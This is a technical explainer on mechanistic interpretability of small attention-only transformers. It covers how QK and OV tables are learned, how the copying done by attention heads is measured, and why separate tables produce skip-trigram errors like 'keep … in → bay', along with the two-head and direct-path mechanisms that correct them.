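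The derivation starts from weights at or near zero and follows the largest term in each weight's gradient. Three statistics are enough to describe the result.

The bigram matrix B records which words directly follow which. If P(i) is the frequency of word i, P(j | i) is the frequency of j among the words that follow i, and the vocabulary has |V| words, then

B_ij = P(i) P(j | i) − P(i) / |V|

The second term subtracts the value expected if every word were equally likely to follow i. In TinyStories, "red" has high values for "ball", "car" and "balloon".

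The interchangeability matrix is S = B^T B. Its entry for two words is large if both often follow the same words, as words with the same grammatical role do. For example, "happy" has large entries with "sad", "excited" and "scared". Frequent words also get larger entries, whatever their role.

The context matrix Φ has a large entry Φ_ij if word j tends to appear somewhere in the text before word i, at any distance. The words for "fish" include "pond", "lake" and "water", and also "fish" itself, since a story that mentions a fish usually does so more than once. (These lists, too, are selections, from the top 30 words in each case.)

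For a single-layer model, early training makes the direct path proportional to the bigram matrix. The OV table, with source tokens as columns, is proportional to SΦ. Written out for an out token c and a source token a, this is

OV entry ∝ Σ_b S_cb Φ_ba

Under this rule, a word *a* promotes every word *b* that tends to come later in texts containing *a*, along with the words interchangeable with *b*. This would account for the column for "perfect". The word promotes itself because texts repeat it, and it promotes "super" and "pure" because they fit in the same places as it does.

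The QK table comes from comparing the OV table with the training text. At every position, one looks up how strongly each earlier token would promote the token that actually came next. One then centres these scores, scales them by position, assigns each to its pair of earlier and current tokens, and averages over the corpus. An entry is therefore large if attending to the earlier token would have led to good predictions after the current one. This is why the heads attend to "perfect" from "looks" and "is", where "perfect" is a plausible next token. The same reasoning explains "Israel … K → nes". The token "nes" tends to occur in texts about Israel, so it appears in the OV column for "Israel". In those texts it follows "K", so the QK row for "K" gets a high score for "Israel".

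The formulas also give the order in which the model learns. After s steps of training, the output matrix has grown roughly in proportion to s, the value matrix to s² and the attention matrix to s⁴. All three start near zero, so the model learns bigrams first, then which tokens each source token should promote, and then where to attend. Since every statistic contains word frequencies, rules about common words should appear long before rules about rare words such as "Knesset".

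To test the theory, Im and colleagues compared the predicted and learned matrices by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two matrices have the same pattern of entries, whatever their overall size, and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. With a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity over 100 passes through the data never fell below 0.9995 for the attention weights, 0.9992 for the value weights and 0.9985 for the output weights. Training at this rate is slow. With a rate ten times higher, the similarity for all the weights was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100.

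By then the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35, which is equivalent to going from guessing evenly among 3,000 words to guessing among about 210. The model had learned a good deal but was still poor at predicting stories, and its tables already matched the theory less closely. The formulas describe the tables early in training and are less reliable for a fully trained model, whose rarer and more specific rules are often the ones listed as striking examples.

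The results plausibly apply to one-layer models, even though they come from a model with three layers. The theorem gives every layer the same leading terms, and it holds for any number of layers up to a limit that depends on the length of the text. For 200 words, the limit is three layers. The guarantee also lasts for more training steps with one layer than with three. At a learning rate of 0.005, it covers eight steps with one layer and five with three, so in both cases the evidence for longer training comes only from the experiment.

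The missing heads and embeddings matter more. Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models have many heads, typically 12, and the published lists suggest that the heads specialize. A theory that starts everything from the same point can't explain why one head ends up with capital letters and another with prepositions. Im and colleagues looked for the same statistics in Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary language model with MLPs, many heads per layer and public snapshots from its training. Early in training, the attention weights agreed strongly with the theory in every layer except the first, and later the heads drifted apart. The exception is awkward because a one-layer model's only layer is its first, though Pythia's first layer can share the computation with many layers above it. The comparison was also indirect, because it tested whether the same tokens resembled one another in the theory and in the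 model and didn't check individual skip-trigrams.

### Entries that mislead

A model may have a rule even if one head's entry for it is small. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head may have a weight of zero for some token because another head attends to the same token and has the same effect. Suppose that two heads both give "keep" an attention weight of 0.5 when the current token is "in", and that the best prediction needs an increase of 3 in the logit of "mind". The two OV entries then have to add up to 6. They could be 6 and 0, or 3 and 3, without changing the model's prediction. Someone who read only the second head's table would find no sign of the rule in the first case and a rule of half the strength in the other.

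The same can happen with source tokens that tend to appear together. Most texts about the Knesset contain "Israeli" as well as "Israel", and the model can attach the prediction to either word or divide it between them. Linear regression has the same problem, since weight can shift between the coefficients of two closely correlated variables with little effect on the fit. Before concluding that a rule is missing, one should look up the out token in the OV tables of all the heads, try related source tokens, and check the direct path, which may already promote the out token based on the current token alone.

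Large entries can mislead too, because the tables contain a value for every pair of tokens, including pairs that never occur in the same text. Such pairs cause few problems in Im and colleagues' model, because its attention matrix has a separate number for each pair, and in the first layer training changes that number only when the two words occur together. But a model with 64-dimensional heads computes its 2.5 billion QK entries from only 6.4 million numbers, so training on some pairs also changes the entries of others.

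For example, `<` in HTML and `$\` in LaTeX both come just before the name of a command, so a head might give them similar queries. If the head learns to attend from `<` to "tbody", the score from `$\` to "tbody" will also rise, even if no LaTeX formula in the training data follows an HTML table. In that case, training would not lower the score, because it never affects a prediction. A list sorted by size could then place this entry next to "keep … in → mind".

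One can count, in a sample of the training text, how often the source token occurs within the 2,048 tokens before the current token, and how often the out token comes next when it does. If the source and current tokens never occur together, a large entry for them doesn't affect the model's ordinary predictions, though it could affect predictions on a text that combined them. If the pair is common but the out token rarely follows, the rule is more interesting, because the model is promoting a wrong answer in a common context.

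## Measuring how much a head copies

Copying dominates the lists of largest entries, but those lists cover a tiny part of each table. Comparing heads, or following one head through hundreds of training snapshots, requires a single number for how much a head copies. Copying is easier to summarise this way than most behaviours, because a copying head raises the logit of the same token it attends to, so its OV table should act a little like a multiple of the identity matrix. Elhage and colleagues still found it hard to identify the right definition and tried several.

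### The diagonal and the top of each column

The diagonal of the OV table is an obvious place to look for copying, since each entry is the amount by which a token changes its own logit. In the one-layer models, these entries are strongly skewed toward positive values. Computing the whole diagonal takes no more work than computing a single column.

The columns need centring first, or a constant added to a whole column would pass for copying.

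Even after centring, a positive entry is weak evidence of copying, because the head may promote thousands of other tokens more strongly. A stricter measure is the share of source tokens whose own entry is among the k largest in its column. If each column were ordered randomly, a token would be in its own top ten once in 5,000 times, so even a score of a few per cent is far above chance.

The choice of k depends on the tokeniser. With k = 1, a token counts only if it promotes itself more than any other token, so "water" fails if it promotes "Water" slightly more. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, used k = 1 for the GPT-2, Phi-2 and Pythia models but k = 3 for Llama 3.1, whose larger vocabulary has more variants of each word. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses k = 5 and tests only the names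 in its prompts, and *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) does the same with the members of sequences such as 1, 2, 3.

Computing a score over the whole vocabulary requires every entry in the table, but a random sample of a few thousand source tokens gives a good estimate.

### Eigenvalues and sets of tokens

Elhage and colleagues settled on a statistic based on eigenvalues. A vector v is an eigenvector of the OV table M, with eigenvalue λ, if Mv = λv. Here v is a mixture of source tokens, with one number for each token in the vocabulary, and λv is the resulting pattern of logit changes. If λ is positive, the mixture raises the logits of the same tokens in the same proportions.

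Suppose that a head's only sizeable entries are these:

| Out token | Source "water" | Source "Water" |
|---|---|---|
| water | 3 | 4 |
| Water | 4 | 3 |

The eigenvector (1, 1) has eigenvalue 7, which is positive because the two tokens as a set promote themselves. The eigenvector (1, −1) has eigenvalue −1, which is negative because each form promotes the other slightly more than itself. Most people would say this head copies the word. The eigenvalues mostly support that description, but the top-1 score is zero.

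In a real table, an eigenvector involves many tokens and usually has both positive and negative entries. The signs divide the tokens into two sets, such as singular and plural words. Tokens in each set raise the logits of their own set and lower those of the other. A set can be as broad as all plural words or as narrow as the different spellings of one word.

To get a single number, one divides the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their magnitudes:

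copying ratio = Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|

The ratio is 1 if all the non-zero eigenvalues are positive real numbers and −1 if they are all negative. For the "water" head it is 6/8, or 0.75. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, a + bi and a − bi. Their imaginary parts cancel in the numerator but add to the magnitudes in the denominator, which pulls the ratio towards zero. Adhikari used this ratio in 2025 for a one-layer model that picks out indirect objects. Ferrando and colleagues describe a cruder version, which counts the positive real eigenvalues and ignores their sizes.

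In practice, one gets the eigenvalues from the 64-by-64 product (W_V W_E) (W_U W_O) instead of the full table.

A random matrix should have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. The Ginibre matrix, whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers, is the closest well-understood case. Elhage and colleagues found that the OV tables of their untrained models had a similar distribution of eigenvalues. For a Ginibre matrix of size 64, the copying ratio has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.02, so even a ratio of 0.2 would be very unlikely by chance.

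In the trained one-layer model, many heads had mostly positive eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues concluded that 10 of the 12 heads were copying significantly, which matched their impression from reading the tables. This agreement is reassuring, but the two assessments were not fully independent, since the same people made both and followed no fixed rule when reading the tables.

### A perfect ratio without copying

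A head can have only positive eigenvalues and still contain tokens that lower their own logits. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and this OV table:

| Out token | Source token 1 | Source token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Token 2 | 2 | 4 |

The eigenvalues add up to the trace, −1 + 4 = 3, and multiply to the determinant, −4 + 6 = 2, so they are 1 and 2, and the copying ratio is 1, its maximum. But few people would say this head copies, because attending to token 1 lowers the logit of token 1 by 1 and raises that of token 2 by 2. The head favours token 2 whichever token it attends to, by 3 when it attends to token 1 and by 7 when it attends to token 2.

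Token 1 can lower its own logit, even though both eigenvalues are positive, because the eigenvectors (3, −2) and (1, −1) point in almost the same direction. Token 1 is the vector (1, 0), which equals (3, −2) − 2 × (1, −1). The table leaves (3, −2) unchanged and doubles (1, −1), so the result is (3, −2) − 4 × (1, −1) = (−1, 2). The subtracted part grows more than the other part, which lowers token 1's own logit by 1. If the eigenvectors were at right angles, this could not happen. Centring the columns doesn't help. The eigenvalues become 0 and 2, and token 1 still lowers its own logit, now by 1.5.

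The trace is also the sum of the diagonal entries, so dividing it by the number of tokens gives the average change in a token's own logit, here 1.5. Since the trace is the numerator of the copying ratio, the ratio is positive exactly when this average is positive. This is why Elhage and colleagues describe a matrix with positive eigenvalues as "copying on average".

Averaging the diagonal hides how copying is distributed across tokens. With 50,000 tokens, a trace of 50,000 could mean that every token raises its own logit by 1, or that 500 tokens raise theirs by 100 and the rest do nothing. Top-k scores distinguish these two heads, but they don't measure the size of the entries, so a head with a negligible effect on the predictions can still score 100%. The copying ratio has the same weakness, because multiplying the whole table by 0.001 leaves it unchanged.

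All of these measures also give a token that appears once in a million words the same weight as "the", and none of them uses the QK table. A head could therefore score very well because of tokens it never attends to. Elhage and colleagues kept the eigenvalue statistic because it agreed with the other definitions and with inspection by hand, and described it as strong but imperfect evidence.

### Copying gender, number or tense

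In models slightly larger than the ones in their paper, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronoun or verb form. Such a head passes on a property of the source token without necessarily promoting the token itself. Whether this counts as copying depends on what one wants to measure.

Two hypothetical heads can have the same trace and copying ratio even though one copies only grammatical number and the other copies exact words. Suppose the vocabulary has 5,000 singular and 5,000 plural words. In the first head's table, each word raises the logit of every word in its own group by 0.1 and lowers that of every word in the other group by 0.1. The table's only non-zero eigenvalue is 1,000, so its trace is 1,000 and its copying ratio is 1. The second head's table has 0.1 everywhere on the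 diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives the same trace and ratio. (A head of dimension 64 could not store this table exactly.) The top-10 score easily distinguishes the two heads. It is 100% for the second, whereas in the first table each word ties with 4,999 others for first place.

Eigenvalues can also miss the transfer of a property altogether. If "Anna" promotes only "she", and "she" promotes nothing, all the eigenvalues are zero and the ratio is undefined. In such cases, one can choose pairs of words in advance and count how often the second word is near the top of the first word's column. Elhelo and Geva did this with about 250 pairs of nouns and pronouns, such as "Anna" and "she" or "viewers" and "they". In Pythia 12B, 16 heads put the right pronoun in the top ten for at least 15% of the pairs. When Elhelo and Geva switched off up to 150 of the highest-scoring heads, accuracy on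 a pronoun task fell from 0.88 to 0.46. Switching off the same number of random heads only reduced it to 0.86.

The paper's verb test uses pairs such as "ask" and "asked", so it measures how much a head changes tense rather than how much it copies tense. Pairs of different verbs in the same tense, such as "walked" and "was", could be used to measure copying.

There is good evidence that copying a word and copying its meaning are separate abilities, at least in larger models. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) gives every head two scores, both measured by transplanting the head's output from a prompt that contains the text to be copied into one that doesn't. The token score is the rise in the probability of the next token. The concept score is the rise in the probability of the token after that, where the two tokens begin a single word, such as the "w"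 and "ax" of "waxwing". A head that makes the second token more likely in advance probably carries the whole word.

The heads' scores for token copying and concept copying were uncorrelated, so a single score would have hidden the difference between the two kinds of copying. In Llama-2-7b, disabling the top token copiers left the model unable to repeat nonsense text but did not impair translation. Disabling the top concept copiers made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at verbatim copying. The results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

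### Checking the scores against behaviour

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, compared the eigenvalue ratio with how much heads copy when the model runs. They fed each model sequences of 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and computed each head's effect on the logits. After centring the effects and setting the negative ones to zero, they measured the share of the increase that went to the token the head was attending to. They rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1 and averaged it over ten sequences. In small attention-only models, this score correlated well with the eigenvalue ratio. So tables like the two-token counterexample are probably uncommon in practice, although a test on random tokens doesn't measure how often a head copies in ordinary text.

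Papers from 2026 mostly use scores related to this behavioural one. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) repeats a sequence of 50 random tokens and measures how much each head adds to the logit of the correct next token, compared with 512 random tokens that are not in the sequence. This comparison makes the score independent of the size of the head's output. The paper uses the score to rule out copying in ten heads of a Llama model that respond to a user's stated opinion, all of which scored near zero.

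*The Readout Shortcut* (2026) multiplies a similar score by a measure of whether the head attends to the right place, using sequences of digits and mathematical symbols. It then compares the twenty highest-scoring heads with the twenty that ranked highest in a causal test on arithmetic. The lists shared seven heads in a Gemma model and five in a Llama model, both well above chance, but only two in a Qwen model, which is about chance level. A high score on random sequences therefore does not guarantee that a head matters for a particular task.

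Elhelo and Geva's top-k score, which is computed from the weights, is the most thoroughly tested measure. They compared each head's score with how often the head promoted a word after prompts such as "This is a document about England". When they forced the heads to attend only to the last word, the correlation for copying in Pythia 12B was 0.89. With normal attention it fell to 0.60, and in Pythia 6.9B it fell from 0.88 to 0.45. The OV scores were the same in both conditions, so the drop must come from where the heads attend. In Llama-3.1 8B the correlation fell only from 0.76 to 0.73.

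They also switched off the top copying heads in Pythia 12B, which reduced accuracy on a copying task from 1.00 to 0.68. On the narrower task of copying names, accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.24. Removing random heads had no effect on either task. The scores therefore identify heads that matter for copying, but the model still copied about two thirds of the ordinary words without them.

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested copying more directly. Early in training, Pythia models complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "John" more often than with "Mary". In the 160-million-parameter model, they picked 21 heads that contributed to this mistake. At the first mention of the repeated name, they replaced only the value vectors these heads read, using the vectors for the other name. The original name's logit fell by 2.0 and the substitute's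 rose by 2.3, so the heads' output follows the name at the source position. They trust this test more than scores based on the output alone, because a head's output can look like copying without causing the behaviour. When they removed a direction that seemed to encode the repetition, the model's mistake got worse.

Such a swap would reveal nothing new in a one-layer attention-only model, because the OV table already gives its effect up to the final normalisation. A more useful check is whether the head copies the tokens it attends to in ordinary text. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports a similar check for a head in GPT-2 Small that does the opposite of copying. For 84.70% of tokens in the OV table, the token itself was among the ten that attending to it suppressed most. In web text, among pairs of tokens where the head's attention was large, the figure was 78.24%. Counting the ten most promoted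 tokens instead would test a copying head, and doing so on web text would give more weight to common words, unlike the eigenvalue ratio.

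## Why a head that learns "keep … in mind" also promotes "keep … in bay"

Splitting a head into two tables does little harm to copying. If an earlier "perfect" is a good guess after "looks", it is usually a good guess after "is" too, so the same OV column works for both. Set phrases such as "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" are harder, because the right word depends on whether the current token is "in" or "at". A head that learns both phrases will also promote "bay" after "in" and "mind" after "at".

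In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan call such rules OV-incoherent, meaning they share a source token but need different out tokens depending on the current token. A single head cannot implement several of them without errors, because the OV table does not depend on the current token.

### The grid for one source token

Take a text that contains "keep", and compare what a head does when the current token is "in" with what it does when the current token is "at". In both cases, "keep" changes the logit of an out token by

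(attention weight from the current token to "keep") × (OV entry for the out token in the column for "keep")

Suppose that the attention weight is 0.5 from "in" and 0.4 from "at", and that the OV column for "keep" has +4 for "mind" and +5 for "bay". Multiplying gives four changes:

| Current token | Change to "mind" | Change to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| at | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The head has learned both phrases, and in each it raises the right word by 2.0. But after "in" it raises "bay" by 2.5, more than it raises "mind".

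A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" to some extent. Attention weights are never negative, so the head can raise "mind" after "in" only if the OV entry from "keep" to "mind" is positive, and "bay" after "at" only if the entry from "keep" to "bay" is positive. The attention weight from "in" to "keep" times the entry for "bay" is then positive too, so the head also raises "bay" after "in".

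Training can reduce the unwanted change, but only at a cost. Lowering the attention from "in" to "keep" weakens "in → mind" in the same proportion as "in → bay". Lowering the OV entry for "bay" weakens "at → bay" too. The four changes always satisfy

(in → mind) × (at → bay) = (in → bay) × (at → mind)

because both sides multiply the same two attention weights and the same two OV entries. In the example, both sides equal 4. If training halved "in → bay" to 1.25 and kept both wanted changes at 2.0, "at → mind" would have to double to 3.2.

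In the language of linear algebra, the grid has rank one, since each row is a multiple of the other. The ideal grid would have 2.0 for "in → mind" and "at → bay" and zeros for the other two. Its rank is two, so no choice of weights and entries can produce it. If we measure the error by adding up squared differences, the head has several equally good compromises. It can learn one phrase perfectly and ignore the other, or raise all four logits by 1. Either way the squared error is 4, half of what it would be if the head did nothing. With ten phrases of equal strength, each with its own preposition and last word, the best compromise would still leave nine tenths of the error. (Training minimises a different loss, so these fractions are only a guide.)

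The head also can't change which of the two words it promotes more. After "in", it promotes "bay" more than "mind" by 0.5 × (5 − 4) = 0.5, and after "at" by 0.4. A different attention weight would widen or narrow this gap, but only a negative weight could reverse it. If the two OV entries were equal, the head would promote both words equally, and other parts of the model would have to determine which one ranks higher.

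Elhage and colleagues compare the two tables to a function of three variables that one has to write as a product:

f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) f₂(a, c)

Let a be the source token, b the current token and c the out token. Since b and c never appear in the same factor, the function can't represent a preference for particular combinations of the two. The comparison is loose because the attention weight also depends on the rest of the text, but within any one text the grid of b and c values has rank one. A table with a separate entry for every combination of three tokens would need 50,000³ (125 trillion) entries, 25,000 times as many as the QK and OV tables combined.

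Im and colleagues' model stores its attention and value matrices at full size and would have the same problem with "keep", so the low rank of the tables is not the cause.

### Correcting the order with the direct path

The direct path has a separate entry for every pair of current and out tokens, so it can favour "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". Suppose it adds 1 to the logit of the right word in each case and subtracts 1 from the wrong one. The totals are then:

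| Current token | Change to "mind" | Change to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 2.0 + 1 = 3.0 | 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 |
| at | 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 | 2.0 + 1 = 3.0 |

The right word now gains more in both rows, although the wrong ones still gain something.

The direct path ignores everything before the current token, so the correction lowers the logits of "bay" after "in" and "mind" after "at" by 1 in every text, even those without "keep". Lowering a logit by 1 cuts a word's odds by 63%. The model would therefore make worse predictions on a warehouse manual with instructions to unload pallets "in bay 4", even if the manual never used the word "keep".

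Often no correction is necessary, because the direct path already reflects how often one word follows another. If "mind" follows "in" twenty times as often as "bay" does, the direct path puts "mind" ahead by about 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. The head's preference of 0.5 for "bay" reduces the ratio from 20 to 1 to about 12 to 1. The head reverses the order only when the two words are almost equally common after the current token, or when the wrong word is more common. Otherwise, the error just gives "bay" some probability that should have gone to other words.

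A second head can help as well. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) describes how two heads together can avoid such errors completely.

### The published examples

Elhage and colleagues call these errors skip-trigram "bugs" and give two more examples. One involves QCanvas, a class in the Qt programming library for working with pixmaps (images stored as grids of pixels). The other is "Lloyd … Catherine", which they think refers to Catherine Lloyd Burns, an actress and writer.

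Names and code are prone to this problem because tokenisers often split them. Suppose a tokeniser splits "Lloyd" into "L" and "loyd", and "Catherine" into "C" and "atherine". A head might attend to an earlier " Lloyd" token from both "L" and "C", and promote both endings. This would help complete both names but also promote "Latherine" and "Cloyd". Similarly, a head that links pixmaps with both "P → ixmap" and "Q → Canvas" would also promote "PCanvas" and "Qixmap", neither of which is a Qt class.

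Copying can run into the same problem. A head that copies " Ralph" should promote the whole token after "and", but "alph" after "R". If one head does both, it also promotes "R Ralph" and "andalph". This could be one reason some heads partly specialise in words the tokeniser has split, though I know of no test of this idea.

The researchers describe their examples as slightly cherry-picked but say that such errors are very common in the published tables. They give no count, and they used their own judgement to decide which rules were unwanted. A source token can have many current tokens and many out tokens without causing any errors, as with the sixteen rules for "perfect".

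Elhage and colleagues find these errors interesting because the tables explain behaviour that seems incomprehensible from the outside. The tables show why "bay" becomes more likely after "keep this in", an error that someone who saw only the model's predictions might blame on the training text. They also predict a second error, in which "mind" becomes more likely after "keep this at".

### What the errors cost

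Elhage and colleagues thought that promoting all four combinations probably helped the model on balance, but they did not measure how much the wrong ones add to the loss. Nobody seems to have published a measurement since.

As a rough example, suppose that without the head, the model gives "mind" a probability of 1% after "in" and "bay" a probability of 0.05%. The head raises their logits by 2.0 and 2.5, which raises the probabilities to 6.9% and 0.57%. The loss at each position, in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If "mind" comes next, the head reduces the loss by 1.9 nats. Without the unwanted rise in "bay", the loss would be only 0.005 nats lower.

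The loss rises by this 0.005 nats at each position where "in" attends to "keep" with a weight of 0.5 and "bay" doesn't come next. It falls by almost 2 nats each time "keep … at bay" occurs. Ignoring the other current tokens, the OV entry for "bay" therefore lowers the total loss if there are fewer than about 400 of these "in" positions for every "keep … at bay".

That is not a safe margin, since "in" is a very common word and a long text may contain dozens of them after a single "keep". However, the added loss shrinks quickly as the attention weight falls, to only about 0.00014 nats at a weight of 0.05. Whether the head lowers the loss overall therefore depends on how often the phrases occur and how strongly it attends to "keep" in texts where neither phrase follows.

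The closest thing to a measurement is in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Turner and colleagues randomly sampled 7,765 table entries from their one-layer model, including some that involve the MLP, removed them individually, and recorded how the average loss over a billion tokens changed. The helpful entries reduced the loss by a total of 1.44 × 10⁻⁴ nats per token, while the harmful ones increased it by 1.12 × 10⁻⁵, about a thirteenth as much.

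This fits the idea that the errors hurt the model less than the correct predictions help it, but it can't show whether that holds for skip-trigrams, because removing the OV entry from "keep" to "bay" removes both "keep … at → bay" and "keep … in → bay". If the good rule helps more than the bad one hurts, the entry counts as helpful and the total doesn't show the error. Turner and colleagues did find that a single entry typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

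Their method could be adapted to measure the errors separately. Let w be an OV entry, A the head's total attention to the source token, and p the probability of the out token. Removing the entry changes the loss at that position by

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−Aw))) + Aw if the out token comes next

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−Aw))) otherwise

Turner and colleagues average this over all positions. Averaging only over positions where the current token is "in" would give the effect of "keep … in → bay" alone. In the example above, p is 0.0057 and Aw is 2.5, so the second formula gives −0.005, the same result as before.

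Even this would not show how much better a model without the restriction could be. The direct path and the other heads were trained alongside the error and may partly compensate for it, so removing one rule and changing nothing else could understate the harm the restriction does.

### Whether "bug" is the right word

Nothing in the weights marks "keep … in → bay" as a mistake. The head computes it by the same multiplication as "keep … in → mind". Chris Olah made this point in a later online discussion, arguing that an impartial account of the mechanism would list all such skip-trigrams as rules that the model implements. He and his colleagues could tell the good rules from the bad only because they knew the subject matter. Any such distinction requires comparing the rules with the training text or with some other text or task.

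Olah suggested that analysing a model on a particular body of text might automate the sorting. One might even leave out the unwanted rules where the direct path or other heads compensate for them. The description would be simpler, but it might fail on other kinds of text. That worried him because he studies these models mainly to find out whether they will be safe in situations unlike their training. For instance, "keep the forklift in bay 4" is a normal sentence in a warehouse, and a description without "keep … in → bay" would miss part of why the model predicts "bay" there.

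Another way to define an error is to ask what the model would have learned with fewer restrictions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) take this approach to a related problem in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, which they describe as a very preliminary note. Interference weights are unwanted connections that appear when a model has to represent many things in a small number of dimensions. The researchers call these connections "real" because they affect what the model does, but say that the model doesn't "want to have them". One of their two definitions compares the actual weights with the ideal ones the model approximates, and the other depends on whether removing a weight makes the loss worse.

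The two definitions can give different answers for "keep" and "bay". If every combination of three tokens had a separate entry, promoting "bay" after "keep … in" would not lower the training loss, so the rule is an error by the first definition. But removing the OV entry for "bay" may well make the loss worse, because the same entry helps predict "keep … at bay". If so, the entry is not an error by the second definition. I would reserve "bug" for the three-token rule, since both of the table entries behind it may be useful.

 

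The two errors also have different causes. In Turner and colleagues' model, the largest direct-path entry for the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The direct path has no separate QK and OV tables, so this error must come from representing 4,096 tokens in 256 dimensions. "Keep … in → bay" would appear even in a head with unlimited dimensions.

A reader can often tell whether an odd entry in a list of rules is a skip-trigram bug or the result of interference. If it is a bug, the source and out tokens should make sense with another current token, as "keep" and "bay" do with "at", and the source and current tokens should make sense with another out token, as "keep" and "in" do with "mind". If a search of the head's largest entries finds neither, interference is the more likely explanation. Olah suspected that superposition, the overlapping storage that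 produces interference, might also explain skip-trigram bugs without reference to any particular body of text, but he did not work the idea out in that discussion.

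## How models and designers get round the separate tables

A head can't learn both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" without errors if it promotes "mind" and "bay" only by attending to "keep". But attention weights sum to one, so attending to "keep" also takes attention away from other tokens, which changes the head's output too. Small models with ordinary attention heads use this effect to avoid the errors when trained on such rules. Some researchers have instead changed the architecture so that one term can depend on three tokens at once.

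### Two heads that cancel

In May 2023, Anthropic researchers trained small one-layer models with trivial embeddings and unembeddings. The training texts were random tokens, except that certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than they would by chance. These skip-trigrams were OV-incoherent, like the two for "keep".

When there were more rules than heads, the models spread each rule over at least two heads. The researchers compared this to superposition. They thought a layer might store more skip-trigrams than it has heads by letting the skip-trigrams overlap, and warned that studying a head on its own could be misleading. They did not yet know how the heads produced the right answers together, and their diagrams became unreadable as the number of rules grew.

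Two months later, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah at Anthropic worked out the algorithm in a simpler model with two heads. For the rules "0 … 1 → 4" and "0 … 2 → 5", where the numbers are tokens, the heads do the following:

1. Head 0 always attends to the current token. It promotes 4 if the current token is 1, and 5 if the current token is 2, whether or not 0 has occurred.
2. Head 1 attends to 0 if the text contains one. Otherwise, it attends to the current token.
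3. When head 1 attends to 0, it adds nothing. When it attends to the current token, it subtracts exactly what head 0 added.

Suppose that head 0 raises the right logit by 6. There are then four cases:

| Earlier 0? | Current token | Head 0 | Head 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1 | +6 to token 4 | nothing | +6 to token 4 |
| yes | 2 | +6 to token 5 | nothing | +6 to token 5 |
| no | 1 | +6 to token 4 | −6 to token 4 | 0 |
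| no | 2 | +6 to token 5 | −6 to token 5 | 0 |

Without a 0, the next token is random, and the heads cancel to give every token the same probability, which is the best possible prediction. With a 0, the model promotes only the right token. It never promotes 5 after 1 or 4 after 2, the equivalents of "keep … in → bay" and "keep … at → mind".

The rank-one argument doesn't apply because neither head promotes anything by attending to 0. The out token comes from the OV column of the current token, which differs for 1 and 2. The 0 determines only whether head 1 cancels the prediction.

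Someone reading the tables one source token at a time would miss these rules. The column for 0 is empty in head 1's OV table, and head 0 never attends to 0. Head 0 seems to contain two ordinary bigrams, and head 1 seems to contain the same bigrams with a minus sign. To find the skip-trigrams, the reader has to look at the negative entries, compare the two heads, and notice that 0 and the current token compete for head 1's attention.

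According to Conerly and colleagues, two heads can implement a large number of OV-incoherent skip-trigrams with zero loss. This undermined the comparison with superposition, because the rules overlapped when two heads jointly computed a condition, "if 0 is present", that neither could compute alone, not because the model had too few heads. The researchers wrote that they were no longer certain "attention head superposition" was the best description, at least in the strict sense of features as directions in activation space. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), which began as a search for real examples of head superposition, gives the same account of their change of mind.

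In the trained models, the heads divide the skip-trigrams between them, whereas in the algorithm one head predicts and the other cancels. Anthropic asked readers to treat both notes like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. The algorithm is easy to check by hand, so it is good evidence of what two heads can do, but it is weaker evidence of what they do in a language model.

Anthropic kept studying head superposition, and in its *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn, Olah and Conerly describe a different toy model. They generated five "true" heads with random OV weights and attention patterns, and trained a model to imitate them with two heads. The model learned one mixing matrix M, which combined the five attention patterns into two and the five sets of OV weights into two. M had a geometry much like that of superposed features, provided the OV weights were sparse (mostly zero).

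Multiplying the two mixtures out shows where the errors come from. If A_i is the attention pattern of true head i and W_j the OV weights of true head j, the two heads together compute

Σ_i Σ_j (M^T M)_ij A_i W_j

The terms with i = j are the wanted ones, and the others combine the attention pattern of one true head with the OV weights of another, much as "keep … in → bay" combines halves of two good rules. The model applies a ReLU to the result, which removes some of the errors by setting negative numbers to zero. This setup is closer to real superposition than the earlier example but further from a language model. The researchers supplied the attention patterns instead of having the model compute them from tokens, and a mixture of patterns can include negative weights, which a softmax never produces.

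### One head and the direct path

Head 0 in the two-head algorithm always attends to the current token, so its output depends on that token alone. In a model with trained embeddings, the direct path can do the same job, so only one head has to be added. The following construction was worked out by hand, not found in a trained model.

In one construction, the direct path adds 4 to the logit of "mind" after "in" and to that of "bay" after "at", on top of the ordinary bigram statistics. The head's OV table has −4 for "mind" in the column for "in" and −4 for "bay" in the column for "at", and its column for "keep" is empty. The head attends to "keep" if the text contains it and to the current token otherwise.

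| Earlier "keep"? | Current token | Change to "mind" | Change to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | in | 4 + 0 = 4 | 0 |
| yes | at | 0 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| no | in | 4 − 4 = 0 | 0 |
| no | at | 0 | 4 − 4 = 0 |

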